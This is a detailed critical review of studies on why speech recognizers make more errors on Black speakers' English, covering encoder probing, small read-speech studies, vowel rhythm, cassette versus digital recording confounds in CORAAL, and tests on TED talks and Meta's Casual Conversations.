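A system that writes the wrong word for "test" pronounced as "tes" may have missed any trace of the final "t", or detected one and still chosen the wrong word. In *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) looked for such traces in the encoders of wav2vec 2.0 base and Whisper small. Each encoder has 12 layers, and each layer turns a short slice of sound into 768 numbers. The researchers trained a small classifier on those numbers for 6,760 words from Washington and Detroit, leaving the encoders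 unchanged. If the classifier can tell two kinds of words apart from these numbers alone, the encoder has kept information that distinguishes them.

In one test, the classifier detected whether a speaker had dropped the final consonant with about 70% to 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In another, the researchers used words ending in "nt" and "nd". They trained the classifier on the "n" from words that had lost their "t" or "d", then tested it on identifying the ending of fully pronounced words. Its best accuracy was 93% to 96%. When they shuffled the labels as a check, accuracy fell to between 46% and 53%.

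Mojarad and Tang conclude that the encoders treat "tes" as a variant of "test" rather than simply losing the final consonant. They think the classifier was less accurate at telling reduced words from full ones because the two remain so similar inside the model. The aligner's unreliable labels could explain the lower accuracy equally well, since no classifier can consistently match labels that are often wrong.

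The classifier's result for "nt" and "nd" may come from recognizing the words "want" and "and" rather than detecting a faint trace of a "t" or "d". The researchers put no speaker in both the training and test data, but they do not report doing the same for words. They also gave the encoders whole utterances, so the numbers for the "n" in "want" could reflect the rest of the word and the sentence around it. Testing the classifier on words absent from its training data would help to separate these explanations.

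Either way, the encoders usually captured enough information to identify the missing consonant. Some errors on reduced words may therefore arise later, when the system turns the encoder's output into text. The study did not link the classifier's results to transcription errors, so it can't show how many errors arise at that stage.

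## Tests in which speakers read the same words

In the 2020 study, the Black speakers came from the eastern United States and the white speakers from California. The two groups also said different things, apart from 206 short matched phrases. Researchers can avoid both problems by recording people from one region and giving them the same text to read. Two studies from the University of Washington did this for at least some of their recordings. A third, on rhythm, had Black and white speakers read the same paragraph. All three found higher average error rates for Black speakers, but the studies were small and did not establish which features of speech caused the errors.

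### Microsoft's errors on four groups of speakers

Wassink, Gansen and Bartholomew tested Microsoft's recognizer on people from Washington State in a study published in 2022. Wassink's 2021 lecture gives preliminary figures from the same project and describes 16 speakers: six Yakama (a Native American people), four white, three Black and three Mexican American. They talked freely, played word games such as listing farm animals, and read aloud a 342-word version of Aesop's fable about a cat and some mice, which was the only task with the same words for everyone.

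The researchers used CLOx, a program from their own laboratory that sends audio to Microsoft's speech service, and classified the errors by hand. If a speaker said "paced" and the system wrote "pace", they put the error under consonant cluster reduction. If the system wrote "pin" for "pen", they put it under the pin-pen merger, in which speakers pronounce the two words alike. The published study used 18 features of this kind. Some are common in AAE, while others are found in the Pacific Northwest, where "bag" can sound much like "beg".

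The study reported sound-related errors per 100 words, not word error rates. In the preliminary figures, the rate was 1.6 for white speakers, 3.6 for Black speakers, 6.3 for Yakama speakers and 6.6 for Mexican Americans. The Black speakers' rate was more than twice the white speakers', but the lecture lists only the Yakama and Mexican American rates as significantly different from the white speakers' rate. With only three Black speakers, the study had little chance of detecting a difference.

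The published study attributes 20% of the errors to the 18 features. Many of the rest had little to do with dialect, such as "topless" for the town of Toppenish and "our" for "are". But in the lecture's breakdown, errors that the researchers could not classify, such as "changing" for "digging", made up 22% of the errors on Black speakers and 1% on white speakers. This was the largest difference between the two groups for any type of error, and the 18 features do not explain it.

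Mojarad and Tang later wrote, in 2025, that the study had identified consonant cluster reduction as the most frequent feature contributing to AAE-related errors. In November 2026 they described it more cautiously as one of the features most strongly associated with errors across all the groups. In a lecture, Wassink also listed it among the most troublesome features, along with "den" for "then", the vowel of "caught", and a vowel change before "l" that makes "full" sound like "fool".

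In the lecture's breakdown, however, cluster reduction accounted for only about 1% of the errors on Black speakers. The share may be higher in the published study. But if all 18 features together explain a fifth of the errors, even the most frequent one cannot explain much of the race gap.

### Four more systems

In May 2026, Scott and colleagues, including Wassink, published a similar comparison of Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM. Scott's 2023 master's thesis, *A Comparative Analysis of Transcription Errors from Major Commercial Automatic Speech Recognition*, reports the same error rates and dates the tests to July and August 2022. Scott left out Microsoft because the earlier study had covered it. Scott worked for Amazon at the time, though not on its recognizer.

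According to the paper, four people from each of the four groups read a word list, with each word in the same phrase, as in "write pen today". The Black and white speakers read the same list, so their results can be compared on the same words. The other two groups read a different list.

| System | Black | White | Black-white gap in points | Ratio | Mexican American | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
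| Apple | 24% | 14% | 10 | 1.7 | 24% | 24% |
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 2 | 1.3 | 13% | 12% |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 10 | 1.6 | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 0 | 1.0 | 35% | 23% |
| Average | 20% | 14.5% | 5.5 | 1.4 | 23% | 20.5% |

Scott and colleagues describe the gaps as consistent across systems, but IBM's system had no gap between Black and white speakers, and Amazon's had a gap of only 2 points. Scott's thesis also covers an older IBM model, closer to the one in the 2020 test. The older model's error rates were 26% for Black speakers and 22% for white speakers. IBM may have improved its system for Black speakers, or the difference may be due to chance.

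The study probably had three Black speakers, not four. The paper first says that each group had two men and two women, but a later table lists three Black and five Yakama speakers, as Scott does in the thesis. Dividing the paper's error counts by the thesis's word counts gives the published rates for Black and white speakers to within about a percentage point. Scott also says in the thesis that these rates combine the word lists with the fable, which the paper does not mention. Scott took the recordings from the same collection as Wassink, and both describe the Black speakers as one man and two women. The two studies probably used the same Black speakers, so they are not independent evidence.

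The paper reports that the differences between groups were highly significant (p < 0.001), which is hard to accept for a comparison of three Black speakers with four white speakers. There are 35 ways to divide seven people into groups of three and four, so even if every Black speaker had a higher error rate than every white speaker, chance would produce that result one time in 35, or about 3% of the time. A test that assumes more about how error rates are distributed can give a smaller p-value, but three people can't represent Black speakers in Washington State, let alone elsewhere.

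The average gap was much smaller than the 16 points in the 2020 study, where regional differences may have inflated the gap. But people also read more carefully than they talk, and the companies had had three years to improve their systems. The study was not designed to separate these explanations, and three Black and four white speakers would be too few to do so.

Speakers reading set texts like these also have no chance to use AAE grammar. The paper nonetheless concludes that pronunciation "rather than lexical or syntactic factors" remains a primary source of bias. Its results, like the earlier ones from matched phrases, show that a gap can arise without differences in grammar, but they do not measure how much grammar would add to the gap in conversation.

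### The phonetic error rate

To connect the errors to particular sounds, Scott and colleagues devised a phonetic error rate. They calculated it in three steps:

1. They took a transcription of the sounds each speaker had actually made, which linguists had prepared by hand.
2. They looked up each word the system wrote in a pronouncing dictionary adapted to the Pacific Northwest, which gave a second sequence of sounds.
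3. They lined up the two sequences, counted the substituted, missing and added sounds, and divided by the number of sounds the speaker had made.

Suppose a speaker says "caught" with the vowel of "law" and the system writes "cut". The speaker's sounds are "k", "aw" and "t", and the dictionary lists "cut" as "k", "uh" and "t". One of the three sounds differs, so the phonetic error rate is 0.33, while the word error rate is 1.

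The method assumes that a wrong word comes from a misrecognized sound, for example that a system wrote "cut" because it recognized "aw" as "uh". Scott and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong, since they could not observe how the systems chose their words. A system might also write "cut" because it calculated that the word was more likely to appear next to the others.

The measure can also score a wrong transcription of dialect speech better than a correct one. If someone says "tes" for "test" and the system correctly writes "test", the dictionary supplies a final "t" that the speaker didn't pronounce. The phonetic error rate is then 0.33, although the word error rate is 0. If the system writes "Tess" instead, the word is wrong but the phonetic error rate is 0. Scott points out that the method also penalizes a system that correctly writes "pen" when the speaker pronounces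 it as "pin".

The phonetic error rates were 42% to 54% lower than the word error rates, depending on the system. The paper says this confirms that the bias lies mainly in acoustic modeling, but the phonetic rate would usually be lower whatever caused the error, because a wrong word usually shares some sounds with the right one, as "cut" does with "caught". The relative differences between the groups in Scott's thesis were also much the same with either measure.

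### The vowels of "caught" and "pen"

Scott and colleagues looked for eleven features of pronunciation and concluded that the pin-pen merger and a distinct vowel in "caught" mattered most. Many Americans pronounce "caught" and "cot" alike, and the researchers thought that systems trained mostly on such speakers would have trouble with people who pronounce them differently.

The Black speakers used the distinct "caught" vowel 13 times. Apple's and IBM's systems each got the word wrong 6 times, Google's 5 times and Amazon's once. The white speakers used it 16 times, and Apple's system made 5 errors, IBM's 3, Google's 1 and Amazon's none. For the pin-pen merger, Apple's and Google's systems each made 4 errors in the Black speakers' 16 examples and 1 in the white speakers' 14. IBM's made 2 errors in the Black speakers' examples and 3 in the white speakers'.

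These counts are too small to establish a pattern, and a single word accounts for many of the errors. In the full list of errors in Scott's thesis, every error on the Black speakers' distinct vowel involved the word "caught". The systems wrote "cut", "talk" and "Scott", among other things, but never "cot", although the paper says that "cot" appeared six times for Black speakers. Writing "cot" for "caught" would not have counted as an error under the thesis's scoring rules, because the dictionary listed both pronunciations of "caught" and so treated the two words as homophones.

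The two groups also kept the vowels distinct about equally often, 4.3 times per Black speaker and 4 times per white speaker. If the systems did worse only on the Black speakers' version, something else about their speech or their recordings must have caused the difference.

Consonant cluster reduction didn't distinguish Black speakers from white speakers either. It occurred 8 times per Black speaker and 8.75 times per white speaker. Each system made zero to three errors on the Black speakers' examples. Scott counted "often" without a "t" as a reduced cluster, although Americans of many backgrounds say it that way.

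These features were far too rare to explain the race gap. Apple's system made 1,854 errors on the Black speakers, and only 13 were on words with one of the features. Removing those 13 would have lowered its error rate by less than 0.2 percentage points, compared with a gap of 10 points. Across the four systems, the features coincided with 0.6% of the errors on Black speakers.

As a check, Scott and colleagues examined the audio of 200 errors and found evidence of the expected feature in about 85% of those they had classed as phonetic. It is unclear how they chose the 200, because their table contains only 133 errors that coincided with a feature. Hearing a feature in the recording also doesn't establish that it caused the error.

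Scott's software found no examples of several common AAE features, such as "dis" for "this". It may have missed some, but people also pronounce words carefully when they read from a list. The 10-point gaps for Apple and Google therefore arose in speech with few of the features the researchers were looking for. The causes could include finer differences in vowels, the speakers' voices or the recordings.

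### Rhythm

A count of dropped consonants and merged vowels would also miss rhythm. In *Exploring Sources of Racial Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2023), Lai and Holliday tested whether rhythm could explain errors by Deepgram, a commercial end-to-end system. They had 20 Black and 19 white speakers read the first paragraph of the Rainbow Passage, a standard text in speech research. They discarded phrases with hesitations or background noise, which left 496. Deepgram's word error rate was 8.4 percentage points higher for the Black speakers.

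Differences in age and recording conditions could each account for part of the 8.4 points. The Black speakers were high school students aged 15 to 19 from Pennsylvania, and the researchers recorded them at school. The white speakers were aged 19 to 61, lived in Pennsylvania or Tennessee, and took part online. Mojarad and Tang's 2025 study of CORAAL had found much higher error rates for children and teenagers than for people in their twenties.

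Lai and Holliday divided each phrase into stretches of vowels and stretches of consonants, and calculated seven measures from their durations. The one that proved most important, VarcoV, expresses how much the vowel stretches vary in length:

VarcoV = 100 × (standard deviation of vowel durations) / (average vowel duration)

If three vowels last 60, 100 and 140 milliseconds, their average is 100 and their standard deviation is 40, so VarcoV is 40. If the speaker says the phrase twice as fast, all the durations halve and VarcoV is still 40. VarcoV therefore reflects the pattern of long and short vowels, not the overall speed.

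| Measure | What it describes | Black speakers compared with white speakers | Did its relation to errors differ by group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| %V | Share of the phrase taken up by vowels | No significant difference | Not examined |
| ΔV | Variation in vowel length | No significant difference | Not examined |
| ΔC | Variation in consonant length | No significant difference | Not examined |
| VarcoV | ΔV adjusted for speed | 6.5 lower (p < 0.001) | Yes |
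| VarcoC | ΔC adjusted for speed | 3.2 lower (p = 0.052) | No (p = 0.967) |
| nPVI-V | Difference between neighboring vowel stretches, adjusted for speed | 4.1 lower (p = 0.055) | No (p = 0.092) |
| rPVI-C | Difference between neighboring consonant stretches | No significant difference | Not examined |

Phrases with more variable vowel timing (a higher VarcoV) had more errors among the Black speakers but fewer among the white speakers. Lai and Holliday conclude that this variability contributes to errors on AAE but not on white speakers' English, and they recommend adding timing information to acoustic models.

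But the Black speakers had a lower average VarcoV than the white speakers. Judging by the pattern among the Black speakers, this less variable timing should have reduced their errors and narrowed the race gap. Rhythm may help explain which of a Black speaker's phrases a system gets wrong, but this result doesn't explain why Black speakers had more errors overall.

The relation was also weak. The paper reports that VarcoV and the speaker's group together explained 45% of the variation in error rates between phrases (R² = 0.45), but the model's F-statistic implies only about 9%. The model left out four unusually influential phrases and treated the other 492 as independent, although they came from only 39 people. It also did not adjust for the words in each phrase. A few speakers or a few difficult phrases could therefore have influenced the result.

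*Rhythm and the role of rhythmic variation in speech recognition* (Lai and Holliday, 2024) analyzed only AAE speakers and again found more errors in phrases with a higher VarcoV. Errors were also more frequent when vowels took up a smaller share of the phrase. Lai and Holliday suggest that speakers shorten unstressed vowels and repeated words, and that some AAE speakers pronounce the vowels of "time" and "boy" without the usual glide at the end. In 2023 they used the missing glide to explain why Black speakers' vowel timing was less variable. The missing glide could raise or lower VarcoV, depending on the other vowels in the phrase, so which pronunciation, if any, caused the errors cannot be determined from a high VarcoV alone.

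## Recording quality as a rival explanation

Poor recordings cause recognition errors for any speaker. If the people who use the most AAE features also have the worst recordings, researchers may blame dialect for errors caused by equipment. Lai and Holliday's rhythm study had this problem on a small scale, because they recorded the Black students at school while the white speakers took part online. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) argued in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* that the problem also affects CORAAL, the source of much of the AAE speech in this research.

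### Dialect and equipment that vary together

Suppose a researcher recorded interviews on cassette in a town where speakers use many AAE features, and another researcher used a digital recorder in a town where speakers use few. A recognizer gets 40% of the words wrong in the first town and 20% in the second. Dialect, the cassettes, or both could account for the 20-point gap. Interviewing another hundred people in each town in the same way would not show which, because every new speaker with many AAE features would also be on cassette. Digital recordings of similar speech from the first town would show which. If the error rate on them was still 40%, the tape made no difference, and if it fell to 20%, the tape explained the whole gap.

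Recording quality is a confounder because it affects the error rate and differs between the groups being compared, but is not part of the dialect effect that the researchers want to measure. Li and colleagues call this "confounding by provenance", because both the speech and the sound quality depend on where a recording came from.

A human listener can also mistake tape noise for dialect. A final "t" is short and quiet, so tape hiss can cover it and make "test" sound like "tes". The linguist who counted AAE features for the 2020 study listened to Princeville's cassettes and may have counted some consonants hidden by noise as ones the speaker had dropped. But noise is much less likely to produce "done changed" or a missing "is", and Princeville's clips had seven times as many grammatical AAE features per word as Washington's. The speech itself therefore probably differed between the two places.

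### Whisper's error rates at seven sites

Li and colleagues ran Whisper large-v2 on the 2021 release of CORAAL, which did not yet include Detroit. They first transcribed whole interviews, including the interviewers' speech:

| Site | Recording | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Rochester | Digital | 13.67% |
| Valdosta | Digital | 19.09% |
| Washington, 2015–2017 | Digital | 19.78% |
| Atlanta | Digital | 21.05% |
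| Washington, 1968–1969 | Reel-to-reel tape | 22.12% |
| Lower East Side | Digital, but no separate microphone for the interviewee | 26.55% |
| Princeville | Cassette tape | 33.16% |

The paper's first list of these figures matches some of them to the wrong sites and lists Princeville's rate under Rochester. The table follows the paper's later discussion, where the three highest rates are for Princeville, the Lower East Side and the older Washington interviews.

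Those three sites had the weakest recording arrangements. The Lower East Side is the most informative because its speakers used few AAE features. Johnson and colleagues measured a dialect density of 0.042 there, about the same as Rochester's 0.047, yet Whisper's error rate was almost twice Rochester's. Valdosta's density was 0.141, more than three times as high as the Lower East Side's, but its error rate was 7 percentage points lower. Dialect density cannot explain either difference, but a missing microphone could. Whisper also did badly on the Lower East Side interviews when Li and colleagues tested only the interviewees' speech, so the interviewers were not the main cause. However, the site has only 10 speakers, and their interviews may have been noisy for other reasons.

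The two sets of Washington interviews suggest that recording on tape doesn't necessarily raise error rates much. Whisper's error rate was only 2.3 points higher on the 1960s reels than on the digital interviews from the same city. The older set also includes children and teenagers, whose speech had much higher error rates in Mojarad and Tang's 2025 study, so age may explain some or all of the difference. But a well-made reel can sound better than a cheap cassette, so the Washington result doesn't show how bad the Princeville cassettes were.

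Error rates also differed among the four sites that used digital recorders and a microphone for the interviewee. Rochester's rate was 5 to 7 points lower than those for Valdosta, Washington and Atlanta. Its lower dialect density may be the reason, although Valdosta had a higher density than Washington and a slightly lower error rate.

OpenAI reported an average error rate of 19.6% for whole CORAAL interviews, with no breakdown by site. Li and colleagues' average of 22.2% is close to this, but it gives every site equal weight. The results for short clips differ much more. OpenAI's paper on Whisper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), gives 16.2% for CORAAL, while Li and colleagues found an average of 34.35% for single utterances. OpenAI standardized the text before scoring, and Li and colleagues switched off Whisper's conversion of numbers and other words into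 written form. The teams probably also cut the clips differently. Such choices can evidently change an error rate as much as a bad microphone can, so comparisons are safest within one team's results.

### The Princeville documentary

On single utterances, Whisper's error rate was 56% for Princeville, compared with 25% to 27% for the two sites in Georgia. To find out whether the cassettes were responsible, Li and colleagues took 316 utterances by Black residents from interviews in *This Side of the River*, a documentary about Princeville. A film crew had recorded the interviews with professional digital equipment, and Whisper's error rate on these utterances was 29.31%.

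Li and colleagues describe the film's interviews as nearly identical in style to CORAAL's and consider equipment the only major relevant difference. That claim is too strong, because the film has different speakers and the paper doesn't report their number or ages. People may also speak more carefully to a film crew than to a linguist trying to elicit casual talk, and the film's editors had a reason to choose clear, fluent passages. Nobody ran the simple check of measuring the dialect density of the 316 utterances.

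Fluency matters because Li and colleagues scored Whisper against word-for-word transcripts. They observed that fillers, repetitions and unfinished words caused some of its errors, such as when a speaker says "on the on the rise" and Whisper writes "on the rise". Edited interviews contain fewer of these disfluencies. The errors also do little harm to the meaning. Li and colleagues used another language model to score how closely each transcript matched its reference in meaning, with 1 being the same. Of the CORAAL utterances with a WER above 30%, 77% scored more than 0.5, which they considered moderate similarity.

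Utterance length may matter even more. Whisper's error rate for Princeville was 56% when it received one utterance at a time but 33.16% when it received whole interviews, only about 4 points higher than for the documentary. The whole-interview figure includes the interviewers, who may have been easier to transcribe. But short clips also give a recognizer little context, and a few invented words inflate their WER. If the film's utterances were longer than CORAAL's, that could account for part of the 27-point drop. In Georgia, the difference between single utterances and whole interviews was only about 4 to 8 points, so short clips raised the error rate more in Princeville. A recognizer needs context most when the sound is unclear to it, and either the cassettes or the dialect could have made Princeville's recordings unclear.

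Whisper may also have been trained on the film. OpenAI collected its training data from the internet, and the film is on YouTube. If the film and its captions were in that data, the 29.31% would be too low an estimate for new recordings of Princeville residents.

Li and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and list speaking style among the factors that later studies should examine. The film makes it unlikely that the dialect alone produced the 56%, but it gives no reliable estimate of how many of the 27 points came from the cassettes.

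Li and colleagues' analysis of the transcripts also supports a difference in language. They trained a small language model on each site's transcripts to predict the next letter, then tested it on the other six sites. Princeville's transcripts were the hardest to predict, with an average perplexity of 10.7, compared with 7.0 to 9.1 for the other sites. Valdosta, the other rural site, was second hardest. Poor sound can hardly explain this, because the models used only text written by human transcribers, though local names and topics could explain some of it. The Lower East Side's transcripts were the easiest to predict, so Whisper's high error rate there looks even more like a problem with the recordings.

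### The fine-tuned model's 82% error rate

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Whisper on half of CORAAL's utterances. They trained only the decoder, which writes the text, and left the encoder, which processes the sound, unchanged. On utterances held back for testing, the average error rate fell from 34.35% to 27.15%. They split the collection by utterance, apparently without keeping each speaker's utterances together. If the same people were in both the training and test data, the improvement for new speakers would be smaller.

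The fine-tuned model's error rate on the documentary was 82.07%, almost three times the original Whisper's. If the model had learned to handle AAE in general, or Princeville speech in particular, it should have done better on Princeville residents, or at least no worse. It must have learned something specific to CORAAL, such as the transcribers' conventions or the typical length of an utterance.

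An error rate that high suggests a general failure, such as ending the transcript too early or repeating text, more than difficulty recognizing particular AAE features. The paper does not categorize the errors, so the cause is unknown. Whatever the cause, lower error rates on CORAAL after training on CORAAL are weak evidence of better recognition of AAE elsewhere. A developer who fine-tunes a recognizer on one collection needs to test it on recordings that other people made with other equipment.

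### What the cassettes could explain in the 2020 study

Koenecke and colleagues had noted that the Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette and all the others digitally, and that dialect researchers often have to combine recordings from different years and devices. They considered this limitation "unlikely to impact our main results". They had kept only interviews with generally good sound, but they did not report a test of whether the cassettes affected the results.

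A rough calculation shows how much the tapes could have affected the average race gap of 16 points. Princeville supplied 21 of the 73 Black speakers, and its median error rate was 0.38. If better recordings had lowered that to Washington's 0.31, the average for Black speakers would have fallen by about 2 points. If they had lowered it to Rochester's 0.20, the average would have fallen by about 5 points, leaving a gap of about 11. This assumes that each site supplied clips in proportion to its speakers and that averages would have moved as much as medians.

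The Washington interviews are the clearest evidence that tape recording can't explain the whole gap. The study used digital recordings from Washington, Sacramento and Humboldt County, but Washington's median error rate was still 13 points higher than Sacramento's and 16 points higher than Humboldt County's. Digital recordings can still differ in sound quality, though, depending on the microphone, its distance from the speaker and the room, and those from the Lower East Side show how bad a digital recording can be for a recognizer. Human transcribers also marked unintelligible passages in more of the CORAAL clips than of the Californian ones, which could mean that CORAAL's sound was somewhat worse or that its speech was harder for the transcribers.

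The cassettes are a more serious problem for the evidence that AAE features caused the errors. Koenecke and colleagues relied on the finding that error rates rose with dialect density, but Princeville had both the highest density and the only cassette recordings. Rochester's low error rate does not separate the two explanations, because Rochester had digital recordings and the lowest density of the three sites. Comparing Rochester with Washington is more useful, because both had digital recordings. Washington had nearly twice the dialect density and a median error rate 11 points higher, which fits the dialect explanation, but the comparison covers only two places.

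Later studies that reuse these interviews can have the same problem. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024) tested newer models on the same three CORAAL sites and matched clips statistically, as the 2020 study had done. Matching on the speaker's age or clip length does not remove the difference in sound between cassette and digital recordings. In the November 2026 study of the null copula, Mojarad and Tang cite Li and colleagues for their caveat about recordings. Recording quality is less of a concern for their 2025 study, which used only the 1960s Washington interviews, so differences between sites can't explain the small effects they found for dropped consonants and "-in" endings.

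### Measuring noise and adding it

Some researchers have since tried to adjust for sound quality, most directly Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) in *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*. They used Fair-Speech, a collection of recordings of 593 people reading requests for a voice assistant. For each recording, they estimated the signal-to-noise ratio and used it to predict the error rate. They then checked whether ethnic groups still differed in the errors that noise did not predict.

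After the adjustment, the groups still differed in all 34 combinations of model and compression setting, and the ratio between the highest and lowest group error rates was 15% larger on average. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that measurable noise does not explain the disparity and may slightly hide it. The 34 results are not independent, since they come from the same recordings and one family of models. A ratio can also grow while the gap in percentage points stays the same. For example, lowering error rates of 10% and 5% by one point each raises the ratio from 2 to 2.25.

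The signal-to-noise ratio also does not capture echo or distortion, as Ginjala and colleagues point out, and they did not run a broader measure of sound quality. A cassette can distort a voice and weaken its high frequencies even when the background is quiet. In Martin and Tang's study of habitual "be", the signal-to-noise ratio had no consistent effect on accuracy, which could mean either that recording quality mattered little or that the ratio measured it badly.

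Another approach is to exclude the worst recordings. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) compares the signal-to-noise ratio across groups of speakers in Fair-Speech and drops recordings below 10 decibels. This keeps a few very noisy clips from distorting the results but does not remove differences among the remaining recordings.

Researchers can also make everyone's recordings worse by the same amount. In an earlier paper, *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), the same team added noise and echo to the Fair-Speech recordings. When the noise was as loud as the voice, the error rate of Qwen3, a recognizer that includes a large language model, rose from 4.7% to 7.4%. A strong echo raised it only to 5.0%. The paper also reports that noise made Qwen3's gap between groups of speakers 1.63 times as large.

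If noise raises error rates more for some groups than for others, the effects of recording quality and dialect are not additive. Suppose a noisy tape adds 5 points to the error rate for mainstream speech and 15 points for AAE. The extra 10 points occur only when the noise and the dialect are both present, so assigning them to one cause is arbitrary. Princeville's 56% could be an example of this, since the recognizer might handle AAE on clean audio and mainstream speech on cassette, but not AAE on cassette. Such an interaction would also mean that tests on clean recordings understate the gap people experience in a noisy kitchen or car.

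### The same voices on different microphones

Recording the same people on several devices at once would separate the effect of equipment from that of speech, because the words and voices would be identical. The AMI collection of meetings was recorded this way, with headsets and distant microphones, though it contains little or no evidence about AAE. According to OpenAI's paper, Whisper large-v2 had an error rate of 16.9% with the headsets and 36.4% with a single distant microphone. The change of microphone alone more than doubled the error rate, and the difference of 19.5 points is larger than the average race gap in the 2020 study. However, a distant microphone in a meeting room also picks up echoes and other people's voices, so this is a harsher test than most interviews.

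For CORAAL, a cheaper experiment would be to copy the digital interviews from Rochester and California onto cassettes like those used in Princeville, digitize them again and compare the error rates before and after. A small increase would largely rule out the cassettes as an explanation. A larger increase for Rochester than for California would be evidence that poor sound widens the race gap. The experiment could not reproduce a badly placed microphone or a noisy room, and it would work only if the copies had roughly the same faults as the original tapes.

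Recording Black and white speakers in the same way would test the race gap more directly. Scott and colleagues cite Li and colleagues' concern and present consistent recording as an advantage of their Pacific Northwest collection. The average gap there was 5.5 points, but this estimate is very uncertain because neither group had more than four speakers.

Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, compared Black and white patients talking with nurses during home care. One of Amazon's transcription services had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a review of medical uses. Both groups took part in the same study, so this gap, unlike the 2020 one, does not depend on comparing two archives. Home size, background noise and where the patient sits could still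 vary by race. A stronger study would give every patient the same clip-on microphone and report each group's sound quality alongside its error rate.

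## Captions of TED speakers and recordings of paid volunteers

Most recordings in research on the race gap are interviews or texts read aloud. Tests on other kinds of speech, such as talks, video chat and phone commands, have had mixed results. In *Fair or Fare?*, Dubois, Holliday and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference between Black and white TED speakers on any of seven platforms. Researchers at Meta, which paid people to record voice commands, found that Whisper large-v2's error rate was more than twice as high for Black participants as for white ones. The studies determined race in different ways, which affects how their results can be interpreted.

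### Seven platforms and 846 talks

Dubois and colleagues tested three platforms for posted videos (YouTube, Facebook Video and Microsoft Stream) and four for meetings (Zoom, BlueJeans, Webex and Google Meet). They used 194 hours of TED talks, one from each of 846 speakers. They uploaded the talks to the video platforms and played them into calls on the meeting platforms through a virtual cable, which avoided the distortion of a loudspeaker and microphone. TED's own transcripts served as the reference.

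TED does not publish its speakers' race, so the researchers assigned it. Coders considered each speaker's biography, name, country of origin and appearance, including skin and hair. Two people chose each label independently, and a third settled disagreements. They classified 651 speakers as white, 104 as Asian, 77 as Black and 14 as Latino.

Dubois and colleagues defend these labels on the grounds that people who discriminate also rely on such impressions. But a recognizer receives only sound, so a label based partly on looks is useful only if it correlates with how people speak. The labels would not distinguish a Black speaker from Lagos or London from one from Detroit. Only 478 of the 846 speakers were native speakers of US English, and the paper does not report how many of the 77 Black speakers were among them.

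The platforms made slightly more errors on speakers who were not white, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.191). In follow-up tests, no platform did significantly worse for Black speakers than for white speakers. Depending on the platform, error rates were 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points higher for men than for women, and 1.6 to 3.5 points higher for non-native speakers than for native speakers. YouTube was the most accurate of the seven, with error rates of 5.1% for native speakers and 7.1% for non-native speakers. The accuracy of its captions had differed by race in the 2017 passage study, but the two studies' recordings are too different to show whether YouTube had fixed the problem.

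The paper gives only one regression estimate for race, 0.11, with no separate estimate for Black speakers, and doesn't specify which groups it compares. The printed standard error of 0.45 must be a mistake, because it would give a p-value of about 0.8. The p-value of 0.191 implies a standard error of about 0.08, so the true effect could plausibly be as high as 0.27, about 70% of the estimate for gender (0.389). Since the gender gap was around 2 points, the study could have missed a race gap of about 1 point, but probably not one close to the 16 points in the 2020 study.

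### Why TED talks may contain little AAE

TED speakers are mostly prominent people giving rehearsed talks. Dubois and colleagues point out that such speakers pay close attention to how they speak and tend to avoid features that listeners consider nonstandard. The researchers therefore caution against taking their result as evidence that captions have no racial bias.

Dubois and colleagues' data offer a hint that style matters. Talks with more common words and shorter sentences had higher error rates, although such talks should be easier to follow. They suspect that these speakers also pronounced words more casually. They did not measure dialect density, but they published the collection, so a linguist could still count AAE features in the 77 Black speakers' talks.

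A low count of AAE features would fit the 2020 findings from Rochester, where Black speakers used few of these features and had error rates close to those of white Californians. But careful speech does not always remove the gap, since Lai and Holliday found one even when their speakers read a set paragraph.

TED talks are also unusually easy for speech recognizers to transcribe. Developers have long used them to train and test speech recognition, so some of the platforms' systems may have been trained on these recordings. Zolnoori and colleagues studied home-care conversations that were neither rehearsed nor public, and found a large gap between Black and white patients.

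### Skin tone in Casual Conversations

Meta, then called Facebook, paid 3,011 adults in the United States to talk on camera about everyday topics, such as whether they would rather work at home or in an office. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021) introduced the collection, Casual Conversations, which has about fifteen one-minute videos of each person. Participants gave their own age and gender. Trained annotators labeled skin tone from the videos, using the six types of the Fitzpatrick scale, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Dermatologists use the scale to describe how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, and according to the paper, it describes darker skin poorly.

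Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition*, tested four recognizers on transcripts of these videos, after cutting out the interviewers. One had learned only from the audiobooks in LibriSpeech. The others had learned from social media videos: 14,000 hours with human transcripts for the supervised model, and over 2 million hours, mostly with machine transcripts, for the semi-supervised model and its larger "teacher". The word error rates, in percent, were:

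| Model | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 27.5 | 30.9 | 34.6 | 34.0 | 37.5 | 37.2 |
| Video, supervised | 11.2 | 13.1 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.0 | 14.8 |
| Video, semi-supervised | 7.8 | 9.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Video, teacher | 6.9 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| Hours of speech | 22 | 160 | 135 | 49 | 89 | 118 |

With error rates weighted by hours of speech, the LibriSpeech model's was 6.8 points higher for the two darkest skin types than for the two lightest. For the teacher model, the difference was only 0.7 points. Both models trained on 2 million hours had their highest error rate for type III, in the middle of the scale. The 30% relative gap that the paper reports for the teacher model is between type III and type I, which has by far the least speech. Across the other five types, the teacher model's error rates ranged only from 8.3%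 to 9.0%.

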